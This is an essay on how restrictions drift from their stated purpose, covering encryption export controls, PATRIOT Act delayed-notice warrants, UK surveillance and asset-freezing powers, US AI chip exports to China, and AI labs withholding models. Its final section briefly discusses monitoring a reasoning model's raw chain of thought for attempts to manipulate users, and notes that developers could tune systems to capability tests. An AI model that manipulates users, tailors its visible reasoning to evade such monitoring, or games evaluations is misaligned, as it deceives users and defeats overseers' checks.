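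Daniel Bernstein, a professor at the University of Illinois, challenged the controls in court. He wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, but the government said he needed a licence to put it on the internet. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code was speech protected by the Constitution. That December she held that the State Department's rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

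Twelve days later, the Commerce Department's rules replaced the earlier ones, so Bernstein's lawyers had to ask the judge to review those too. The president had ordered the transfer before her December ruling, so the transfer is not good evidence that the government was trying to escape the ruling. She ruled against the new rules in August 1997, and an appeals court upheld her decision in May 1999. The following month, the Justice Department asked the court to reconsider.

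Other judges were less willing to intervene. Philip Karn wanted to export a diskette containing source code that had already appeared in a printed book. Judge Charles Richey dismissed his case in 1996 because the arms-export law barred courts from reviewing the president's decisions about which items were "defense articles".

The 1996 Commerce rules still restricted the export of encryption code on disk but not on paper. In 1998 an American company, Network Associates, arranged for a Swiss company to recreate its 128-bit encryption program, PGP, from specifications in a book. A Dutch company sold the result under the PGP name.

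Industry pressure probably did more to loosen the controls than the court cases, although the two coincided and their effects are hard to separate. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations, including Microsoft and the National Rifle Association, formed a coalition against the controls. Some of its members also belonged to an alliance working to make key-recovery products marketable, so they were preparing for either outcome. A 1999 House bill to loosen the controls had 257 sponsors, well over half the chamber. Five committees then produced conflicting versions, and Congress never passed it.

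The administration relaxed the controls in stages. In 1998 Commerce Secretary William Daley said the policy was right but its implementation had failed. That September the administration announced that it would allow exports of 56-bit products without key recovery after a one-time review, except to seven countries it classed as sponsors of terrorism. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of products with any key length to companies and individuals almost everywhere. It still required licences for many sales to foreign governments. Because foreign governments are obvious intelligence targets, the remaining controls fitted the original aim better than those of 1996 had.

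The danger had not shrunk, and stronger encryption was, if anything, making interception harder. The administration eased the rules because the policy was failing and its opponents were gaining support. This is a reason to doubt that the key-recovery conditions had ever closely matched the danger. In September 1999 Clinton also proposed $80 million over four years for an FBI centre to help investigators deal with encryption. Congress could have debated this proposal openly as a law-enforcement measure, but nobody introduced the bill.

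The relaxation was an executive decision, so a later president could have reversed it. Privacy groups asked for a statute to make it permanent but did not get one.

### FREAK and Logjam

The weak encryption stayed in use after the rule that produced it ended. The 1992 conditions limited exportable software to numbers of at most 512 bits in public-key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key. Public-key methods need much longer keys than ordinary encryption for the same security, and the National Research Council recommended about 1,024 bits to protect a 56-bit key. Software makers built the 512-bit option into web servers and browsers so that exported programs could connect to domestic ones, and many server operators never turned it off.

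In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited leftover support for export-grade keys. An attacker between a browser and a website could force them to use these keys, break the keys with modern computers, and read or alter the traffic. FREAK worked against RSA, a common key-exchange method, and relied on errors in browser software. Logjam worked against Diffie-Hellman, another common method, and relied on a weakness in the connection protocol itself.

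When FREAK became public, University of Michigan researchers reported that more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA keys. "Imperfect Forward Secrecy", the paper that disclosed Logjam, found that about 8 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular domains accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman. These weak options existed because of an American export rule, and they exposed Americans along with everyone else, though much of the blame belongs to the people who left them enabled for fifteen years after they became obsolete.

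### The resemblance to AI

This case shares some features with American export controls on AI chips and with the 2026 US order that took the AI models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The technology has civilian and military uses, and officials may rely on evidence they can't publish. A company that sells worldwide also has reason to design its products to get government approval. That gives officials influence over the domestic market, even when their legal power concerns foreigners.

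Encryption controls lost much of their force because the knowledge was already abroad. A good encryption method fits in a book, as the Swiss version of PGP demonstrated, but training one of the most capable AI models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which governments can count and stop at a border. Controls on AI hardware may therefore stay effective for longer, which would also give officials more time to use them for other purposes.

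## Counter-terrorism powers used against ordinary offences

About six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act to give investigators new tools against terrorism. Section 213 lets them search a home or business in secret and tell the occupant afterwards, and they have used it mostly in drug cases. In Britain in 2008, critics complained that powers meant for fighting terrorism were being used for other purposes, after a council used one law to put a family under surveillance over a school place and the Treasury used another to freeze the assets of an Icelandic bank.

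Unlike the encryption controls, which limited what people could have, these laws mostly expanded what officials could do. But they also took a protection away from people for a stated reason, so it is fair to ask whether officials used them for that reason.

### How a delayed-notice warrant works

Officers who search a building in the United States normally have to announce themselves and leave a copy of the warrant and a list of anything they took. The occupant can then challenge the search in court. A delayed-notice warrant, often called a "sneak and peek" warrant, lets officers search while nobody is there and leave without giving notice at the time. They still need a judge's approval and probable cause (good reason to expect evidence of a crime).

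According to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021), a judge can delay notice of a search for 30 days, and then extend the delay, if telling the occupant at once might have certain harmful results. These include flight by a suspect, destruction of evidence, injury and, more broadly, serious jeopardy to an investigation. Senator Russell Feingold warned in 2001 that the government could meet this standard in virtually every case, since a suspect who knows about a search is nearly always harder to investigate.

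Officers usually can't seize anything, but a judge can allow a seizure if they show a reasonable need. The U.S. Department of Justice (2003) gave an example in a letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Agents secretly removed more than 225 kilograms of drugs from a trafficking organisation's house. The traffickers assumed rival dealers had robbed them, so they kept using the telephones investigators were tapping.

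Federal appeals courts considered delayed-notice searches in drug cases in the 1980s and 1990s, before the PATRIOT Act, and disagreed about how good a reason officers needed to delay notice. According to *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (Witmer-Rich, 2014), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, required a strict showing of necessity and, in ordinary cases, notice within seven days. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, required only a good reason for the delay. In the PATRIOT Act, Congress adopted a standard closer to the Second Circuit's and applied it nationwide.

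### How the government defended section 213

The administration told Congress that the new powers were critical to preventing terrorism and that section 213 merely wrote down what courts already allowed. Both claims can be true, but the second makes the attacks a weaker reason for passing the provision. The Justice Department had wanted explicit authority before the attacks, and in 2000 Congress had dropped a delayed-notice provision from methamphetamine legislation.

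Several members of Congress noticed in 2001 that the text covered every kind of federal crime. Jerrold Nadler, whose New York district included the site of the World Trade Center, accepted that investigators might sometimes need to delay notice, but he objected to allowing it in all criminal investigations, asking, "What does that have to do with terrorism?" The Senate passed the Act by 98 votes to 1.

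In July 2003 the House voted to stop the Justice Department spending money on requests for these warrants. The department protested in a letter to the Speaker, warning that the measure would have a devastating effect on efforts to prevent terrorism, "as well as to combat other serious crimes". It said courts had issued only 47 of the warrants by April that year. Its hypothetical examples included a search of the hotel room of a man planning to crash hijacked aircraft into buildings, and a case involving child pornography.

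The letter contains the government's best reply to the charge that it misused a terrorism law. The law's text was never limited to terrorism, and the department said openly that it used the power against drug traffickers. Even the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which said the breadth of use confirmed its worst fears, acknowledged that such searches had existed before the Act. In 2014 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) accused the government of insisting it needed the power against terrorism and then using it for other things. That is a fair complaint about emphasis, but it omits what the department had written eleven years earlier.

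So section 213 is a poor example of purpose drift in the strict sense. The failed attempt in 2000 suggests that the Justice Department wanted the power for drug cases before it had a terrorism argument, and afterwards it wanted the power for both. The department seems to have had mixed motives and to have justified the power publicly mainly by citing terrorism, the more frightening danger. James Comey, then the deputy attorney general, said investigators used such searches only when it "really, really matters". That assurance is easier to check now that judges have to report how often they issue the warrants.

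### What the court reports show

Feingold proposed several limits on section 213, including an expiry date and a seven-day deadline for giving notice. Congress rejected most of them but accepted a reporting requirement when it renewed the PATRIOT Act. For each request, the judge has to report whether the court granted it, the suspected offence and the length of the delay. The federal courts publish the totals every year so that Congress and the public can judge whether the power is still needed.

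The Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions* records 11,129 requests by investigators for new warrants or extensions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2013. Drug cases accounted for 9,401 of them (84 per cent), terrorism cases for 51 (about half of one per cent), and wildlife cases for 15.

Ten years later there were many more requests, and most were still for drug investigations. US Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* puts the drug share of warrant requests at 72 per cent in fiscal 2023. The comparable figure for 2013 is 80 per cent, not 84, because the higher figure includes extensions, which drug investigators often request.

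| Fiscal year | Warrant requests | Extension requests | Drug share of warrants | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2013 | 6,480 | 4,649 | 80% | Administrative Office of the United States Courts |
| 2020 | 19,478 | 11,638 | 71% | US Courts |
| 2022 | 18,229 | 10,180 | 71% | US Courts |
| 2023 | 16,987 | 9,328 | 72% | US Courts |

The 2023 summary lists only the three most common kinds of offence: drugs, fraud (6 per cent) and weapons (5 per cent), so it gives no figure for terrorism. According to the Congressional Research Service, authorities used the warrants in fewer than 250 terrorism investigations in fiscal 2020. Courts issued close to 20,000 of these warrants that year. Unless each terrorism investigation used a great many warrants, terrorism remained a very small part of the total.

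Courts issued about 23 delayed-notice warrants in 2002 and 5,601 in 2012. Witmer-Rich, who thinks covert searches of homes raise serious constitutional problems, warns against reading this growth as a surge in such searches. The reports count any warrant with delayed notice, so they probably count secret home searches together with warrants to track a phone, follow a car by GPS or read e-mail. Investigators used to do some of that tracking without a warrant. If they later began asking judges first, the numbers would rise because privacy protection had improved.

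Congress created the reports to monitor secret entry into homes and businesses, but they can't show how common such entry is. They are more useful for comparing the numbers of drug and terrorism cases, although they don't show which of the drug cases involved a home.

In 2009 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill to cut the standard delay from 30 days to seven, noting in its report that the warrants were "only very rarely used in terrorism cases". Publishing the figures had given critics better evidence, but the final law did not include the change, and investigators' requests kept rising for years.

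### Surveillance over a school place

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, the British law at issue in the school case, is often misleadingly called an anti-terrorism law. Parliament passed it more than a year before the September 2001 attacks, partly to give covert surveillance by public bodies a legal basis that respected human rights. The police and intelligence services used it, as did local councils, which enforce rules on matters such as trading standards and benefit fraud.

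Councils could carry out "directed surveillance", the Act's term for secretly watching particular people in a way likely to reveal private information, without entering or bugging their home or car. By 2008 a council could do so only to prevent or detect crime or to prevent disorder. One of its own senior officers had to consider the surveillance necessary and proportionate, but no court had to approve it.

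Jenny Paton, a mother of three in Dorset, applied for a place at Lilliput First School. Poole Borough Council suspected that the family did not live in the school's catchment area, where children get priority. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Local authority loses school catchment surveillance case*, council staff followed the movements of the parents, the children and the family car between 10 February and 3 March 2008, and told Paton only afterwards. *Landmark IPT Decision on Local Authority’s Use of RIPA*, from the legal blog Panopticon, adds that they went through the family's rubbish.

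Paton complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance by public bodies. The council's lawyer argued that places at the school were "educational gold dust" and that the operation had hardly invaded the family's privacy. The Independent's *Council defends 'minimal' spying* reported that staff had watched the family 21 times in three weeks. The council had also used the Act in two other catchment disputes.

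The council had some reason to investigate. A family that lies about its address can take a school place from a child who lives nearby, and ignoring the lie is unfair to honest parents. But officials could have asked for more documents or interviewed the parents without following children around.

In *Ms. Jenny Paton and others vs. Poole Borough Council* (2010), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that checking a possibly fraudulent school application was not a proper purpose under the Act, and that the surveillance had breached the family's human rights. Poole apologised and said it would stop using the Act for school places. According to the Law Gazette, this was the first ruling the tribunal had published on a council's use of these surveillance powers, ten years after Parliament passed the Act.

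Secrecy partly explains the wait, since people can't easily complain about surveillance they don't know about. Paton knew because the council told her, which the Act did not require. Section 213 is better in this respect because it requires American investigators to reveal the search eventually, although one delay in fiscal 2013 lasted 546 days.

UK Human Rights Blog's *Spying on school parents was unlawful and breach of human rights* (2010) cautioned that the decision against one council might not stop councils from spying on families for similar reasons. The decision came after the spying had taken place, and councils could still authorise their own surveillance.

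### The 2012 reforms

Since November 2012, councils in England and Wales have needed a magistrate's approval under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 before they can begin directed surveillance. The magistrate must be satisfied that the council had reasonable grounds for thinking the operation necessary and proportionate.

The government also limited councils' use of directed surveillance to investigating crimes with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison and certain offences of selling alcohol or tobacco to children. Littering and dog fouling carry only fines, so councils can no longer use the Act to investigate them covertly.

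The threshold might not have protected Paton. Fraud carries up to ten years in prison in England, so a council that treated a false school application as fraud could argue that the offence met the threshold. The council would then have to persuade a magistrate, who could cite the tribunal's ruling in Paton's case.

The reforms may have been well designed without preventing much surveillance. Poole had stopped using the Act for school places in 2010, after publicly losing the Paton case. Other councils could read the ruling and had the same reasons to avoid embarrassment. Any drop in council surveillance after 2012 could therefore be due as much to that case as to magistrates' oversight.

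### The freezing of Landsbanki's assets

On 8 October 2008 the British Treasury used the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 to freeze the UK assets of Landsbanki, a large Icelandic bank that took deposits from British savers through an online business called Icesave. The bank had collapsed, and the British government feared that Iceland would protect savers at home and leave those in Britain unpaid.

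The Treasury could make a freezing order against the bank without accusing it of terrorism. The Act allowed an order if the Treasury reasonably believed that a foreign government or a person abroad had acted, or was likely to act, to the detriment of the British economy or part of it. A separate ground covered threats to the lives or property of British people. A failing bank with many British depositors easily fits the economic wording.

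Drift is hard to show here too, because the government had a real protective aim and announced what it was doing. Still, a reader of the Act's title would not have expected its first target of this kind to be a savings bank. The title itself also caused harm. Icelanders were outraged that Britain had used an anti-terrorism act against an allied country's bank, and the Treasury for a time listed Landsbanki on its website alongside al-Qaeda and other targets of financial sanctions.

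The Act did require both Houses of Parliament to approve such an order within 28 days, and any order would lapse after two years. The Treasury lifted this order in June 2009, after about eight months.

### Why approval by a judge was not enough

America published statistics and little changed, while Britain required approval from an independent decision-maker. That requirement alone can't explain the difference, because American investigators had always needed a judge's approval for a delayed-notice warrant. Judges refused 11 of 11,129 requests in fiscal 2013 and 77 of about 26,300 in 2023.

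A low refusal rate doesn't prove that judges approve requests carelessly, since investigators may not submit weak ones. But section 213 gives judges no reason to refuse a request just because it involves a drug case. The test is whether immediate notice of a search might cause harm, which is often possible in drug investigations.

The seriousness threshold is the more distinctive part of the British reform because it limits what the magistrate may approve. Adding it to section 213 would do little, because drug trafficking carries long prison sentences in the United States and nearly all of those drug warrants would pass. To return the power to its main public justification, Congress would have to restrict it to terrorism, which Nadler and others were already asking about in 2001.

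Paton won because British law listed the purposes that justified surveillance, and the tribunal decided that the purpose of watching her was not among them. An American drug suspect can't challenge a section 213 search on that ground, because the section allows searches for evidence of any federal crime.

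## American export controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and since 2025 it has allowed some sales in return for a share of the revenue. Developers use thousands of these chips to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the market, and AMD, a smaller American rival, sells similar chips. Chips are harder to smuggle than encryption code was, so a licence to sell them to China is valuable, and the officials who grant it can ask for something in return.

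### What the 2022 controls were for

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced chips of its own. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China was using the technology to produce advanced military systems (including weapons of mass destruction), speed up military planning and decisions, and commit human rights abuses. One official added that China used its supercomputers to track its citizens. In the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) also cited "military-civil fusion", China's policy of having civilian companies and the armed forces share technology.

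Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser had described a broader aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). Sullivan said the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He also said the sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could hurt an adversary as well as prevent harm. Covington's *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), a law firm's summary for clients, linked the rules to this speech and called the approach "technology containment".

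The two aims overlap, because a country that can't get good chips will fall behind in both weapons and commercial AI, but they justify different limits. Preventing military use and surveillance justifies limits based on who gets the chips and what they do with them. Keeping the largest possible lead justifies withholding chips even from a Chinese online shop. Officials openly stated both aims from the start, so anyone who accuses a later administration of drift has to say which aim it drifted from.

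### The Diffusion Framework and the H20

In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of 15 January 2025. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes how the framework sorted countries into tiers. Trusted allies got easier access to chips, China and other countries of concern faced strict denials, and the rest had quotas on computing power. The framework also covered exports of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

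Within four months, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework, saying that the rule burdened American companies and damaged diplomatic relations. The Commerce Department never enforced it, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the government sent Nvidia an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. The letter required a licence for the H20 because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of such chips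 in China. President Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had negotiated it down.

The obvious changes between April and August were the trade talks and the payment. Officials could argue that the H20 was well behind Nvidia's best chips and that Chinese companies could buy from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei instead, but both were already true in April.

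### The H200 deal

According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, and that AMD could sell its MI325X. The US government would take 25 per cent. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the decision followed a meeting with Xi Jinping, China's president, and months of lobbying by Huang.

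A Commerce Department rule put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, the department had refused licences for chips like these by default. Under the rule, it would consider applications case by case, provided the chip scored below 21,000 on its measure of processing performance.

Some of the conditions concerned security. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. Other conditions protected American buyers by barring exports that would reduce their supply and by capping shipments to China and Macau at half of what went to US customers for domestic use. The 25 per cent tariff served neither purpose, since paying it does not make a chip less useful to an army.

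The justification had changed as well. Trump said the policy would support jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, still mentioned protecting national security but argued that H200 sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

Trump and the Commerce Department announced all this publicly, so the decision to sell was an openly authorised change of policy. The licence requirement is harder to classify because the government kept it in force on national security grounds while also using it to raise money and in its dealings with Beijing.

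### Charging for permission

The US Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that a harbour charge, which exporters paid as a percentage of their cargo's value, was such a tax because it did not reflect the harbour services they used. The 15 per cent share of H20 revenue is open to the same objection, since the cost of reviewing a licence application doesn't rise with the price of the chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the licences, also bars the government from charging a fee for considering an application.

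The government could argue that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, but that defence is weak because the department asking for the money can also refuse the licence. A court may never rule on it, though, because the companies best placed to sue need their next licence from that department.

The H200 terms avoid some of this trouble by routing the chips through the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent import tariff on them. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia could in principle ship it straight to China. But the easier licence review applies only to chips exported from the United States after testing there, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Applications to export the same chips from other countries still face a presumption of denial.

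Formally, the charge is a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows. An opponent could argue that it is an export tax, which the Constitution forbids, because the chips enter the country only to be re-exported. Officials can cite the testing as a security reason for routing the chips through the United States, although it isn't obvious why a trusted laboratory in Taiwan couldn't do it.

The money is small for the federal government. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so the tariff would have raised about $600 million at most. The licences were probably worth more in trade negotiations, as the exchange involving rare-earth magnets suggests. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* says Washington and Beijing had negotiated the H200 arrangement.

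A government that has struck such a deal has a reason to approve applications quickly. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by The Information, cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. The sources are anonymous, and speed doesn't prove that staff ignored the risks, but the pressure is a worrying sign in a process that was supposed to examine each case.

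### Approved, but mostly not delivered

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing data that the 2018 act normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) lists 3.4 million chips requested for China and more than 879,000 approved from December 2025 to May 2026.

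The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged Chinese military backing, and together they account for about 31 per cent of the total. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), the former US official Chris McGuire calls that share "astonishing" and questions whether Commerce carried out a serious security review.

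These approvals are hard to reconcile with the purpose stated in 2022. Tencent's place on the Pentagon's list doesn't prove that a chip in its data centres would help build a weapon, and Nvidia says the licences set strict conditions and limited volumes. But for months, hardly anyone outside the government and the companies could check how many chips each buyer was allowed.

Few of the approved chips reached China. None had arrived by May, and in July Kessler told the committee that very few had shipped. Beijing was holding them up because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that China had approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. In November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet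 companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was no longer shipping the licensed chips and did not explain why, according to *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (The Straits Times).

### The return to tighter controls

By then the administration had begun to tighten the controls again. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for chips going to a foreign data centre that gives such companies more computing power than about 570 chips at the performance ceiling of the January rule. Exporters also need a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or parent company in the United States.

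The administration had rejected the Diffusion Framework as too burdensome, but its own rule set a lower threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the framework let companies export more than twice that amount of computing power without a licence, as a low-volume order. WilmerHale also doubts that the Bureau of Industry and Security has the legal authority for every part of the rule. The bureau had previously advised that selling computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill, which has not become law, to expand its authority.

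The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. That fits the 2022 aims well. The timing is more ambiguous, because the administration released the rule days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and might have wanted more leverage in negotiations. But the gap in the controls was real, and Congress was pressing for action.

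In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, saying that China could use them to build weapons and commit human rights abuses. By 2025, the controls had also become a source of revenue and a bargaining tool in trade talks. The Trump administration began requiring a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, then said in July that it would grant licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal on rare earths. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licenses.

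In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes what they would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months.
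- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including by Dutch and Japanese companies.

The original House version of the AI Overwatch Act would also have limited the president's freedom to bargain with licences. It required Commerce to tell Congress about certain licences 30 days before approving them (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Congress could then block a licence by passing a joint resolution. Because the president could veto the resolution, the bigger change might have been that he could no longer strike a deal without Congress knowing its terms.

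The year before, Nvidia had led a successful lobbying effort, backed by the White House, to remove the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have let American companies buy AI chips before China could, which is a commercial advantage as much as a security measure.

### Did a vague definition of harm cause the change?

Gupta and Reddie argue that US policy was unstable because nobody had defined the harm precisely enough. Officials warned of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and military modernisation, but these uses of AI are hard to observe. Computing power is easy to measure, so officials built the rules around it. The 2022 controls set limits on a chip's processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI took a similar approach to models, setting a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training.

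Such a number comes with no standard for judging when it should change. An administration that wants to relax a limit doesn't have to show that a particular weapon has become harder to build. The debate can then shift to the limit's cost to American industry, where the companies that own the chips and data centres have great influence. Gupta and Reddie call this "objective drift". They point out that when Commerce withdrew the Diffusion Framework, it discussed industry and diplomacy but did not address the misuse the framework was supposed to prevent.

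Gupta and Reddie's remedy is to define weaponisation by what an AI system can do, or what somebody intends to do with it. Evaluators would regularly test systems on specific tasks, such as designing new toxins, exploiting software flaws or recognising military targets, and officials would adjust the hardware limits to match the results. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers could tune their systems to the tests, and that centralised testing could favour those with privileged access to it.

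A simpler explanation for the framework's withdrawal is that Trump won the election. His administration wanted to sell American technology widely and would probably have dropped the framework however carefully Biden's officials had defined the harm. A definition in a Commerce Department regulation could not have prevented the withdrawal, because the department can rewrite its own regulations.

The same administration imposed the H20 licence requirement in April 2025 and agreed in August to grant licences for a share of the revenue, so the change of president doesn't explain that reversal. Vagueness may have made it easier. If officials had published evidence in April of what the H20 could do in a Chinese supercomputer, they would have had to explain in August why that evidence no longer mattered. But they could still have made the deal, because they had the power to impose the requirement,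 grant the licences and set a price. Their discretion seems a more important cause than the missing definition.

A test based on harm might also have favoured selling the H200. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's military runs small AI models on processors about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training systems to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. If dangerous systems can run on such weak processors, withholding H200s will do little to stop them. The case for withholding them would then have to rest on the dangers of larger models that need thousands of powerful chips, or on the lead that Sullivan wanted to keep.

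### The case for selling

Supporters of the sales say the sales also serve national security. They argue that Chinese developers who build their software around Nvidia's chips will find it hard to switch, and that their money will help pay for American research instead of Huawei's. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the chip controls with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He warns that the chip controls are having a similar effect, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

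The plan to keep China dependent on American chips needs Beijing's cooperation, which Beijing didn't give. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) observe in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that Beijing discouraged Chinese AI companies from buying the H200 even though it was better than domestic chips. Huawei's growth in early 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the American controls of that period, because Washington was approving sales that Beijing was holding up.

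Graylin and Rosenwasser still think the earlier controls backfired, because they pushed China to build cheaper technology of its own and the gap in AI narrowed. That is plausible, but the gap might have narrowed faster if Chinese companies could have bought as many chips as they wanted.

Sullivan's 2022 speech also offers a defence against the charge of drift. He said preserving America's technological edge was both a domestic and a national security issue. If he was right, a new emphasis on business doesn't have to mean a new aim. Selling the H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's latest chips, resembles the older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead. But a purpose this broad can justify either refusing to sell the H200 to protect the lead or selling it to help pay for the lead, so nobody can use that purpose to judge whether the controls are still working.

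Many supporters of tighter controls would say that the original policy was sound and the Trump administration abandoned it. Tighter controls also serve commercial interests, since American AI developers gain when Chinese rivals can't get chips, and OpenAI has supported chip restrictions. "Abandoned" describes the sales more accurately than "drifted", because the administration announced that it was relaxing the controls and gave its reasons. Purpose drift describes the payments better, because the government kept citing national security for a licence requirement that it had started to use as a source of income.

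## AI models withheld from the public on safety grounds

AI developers can also restrict access to their own models without a statute, licence or court order. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a program that wrote convincing paragraphs, because people might use it to produce fake news. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was good at breaking into computer systems. Outsiders usually depend on the company for both the reason and the evidence, because the company chooses what to publish about a model it withholds.

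### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, or weights. Larger models are generally more capable. According to OpenAI's August update, *GPT-2* (2019), the company released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, followed on 5 November. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had first taken the unusual step of withholding the code and training data because of fears about fake news.

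OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says the gaps between releases allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models got larger. In August OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version led it to reconsider. Outsiders therefore knew roughly what would prolong the restriction.

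By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence of misuse. It admitted it couldn't know about every threat, and that determined people could build a similar model without its help. The lack of strong evidence might mean that the fear was exaggerated or that the delay had worked, and it is hard to tell which.

The purpose of the delay shifted a little in its last few months. Other developers had released larger language models since August, so withholding GPT-2 no longer did much to keep such tools from propagandists. In the post that ended the delay, OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the AI community a test case of a complete staged release.

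### Competition enters the explanation

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, its training data, the computing power used and the training method. It gave two reasons, competition and safety, in the same sentence. Both are believable, since a description of how to build GPT-4 would have helped careless developers as well as OpenAI's rivals. But because both were reasons for secrecy, nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI would have published the details without competitors.

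In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Users saw a summary of this reasoning but not the raw text. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for problems such as attempts to manipulate the user. It said this would work only if it didn't train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and it didn't want to show users the unfiltered result. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage as factors in the decision.

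The monitoring argument has some merit, because a company that displays the reasoning will be tempted to clean it up. But monitoring requires only that OpenAI leave the reasoning unaltered, which it could do while letting willing developers read it. Competitive advantage explains the secrecy more directly, because a rival could train its own model on the raw reasoning, a technique called distillation.

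In 2019 OpenAI cited the risk of misuse, but it later gave a mix of reasons that included competition. "Drift" isn't quite the right word for this, because the purpose of any single restriction didn't change. OpenAI first withheld a model, then the details of how it built one, then part of a model's output. The later decisions seem to have had mixed motives, and OpenAI deserves some credit for putting the commercial one in writing.

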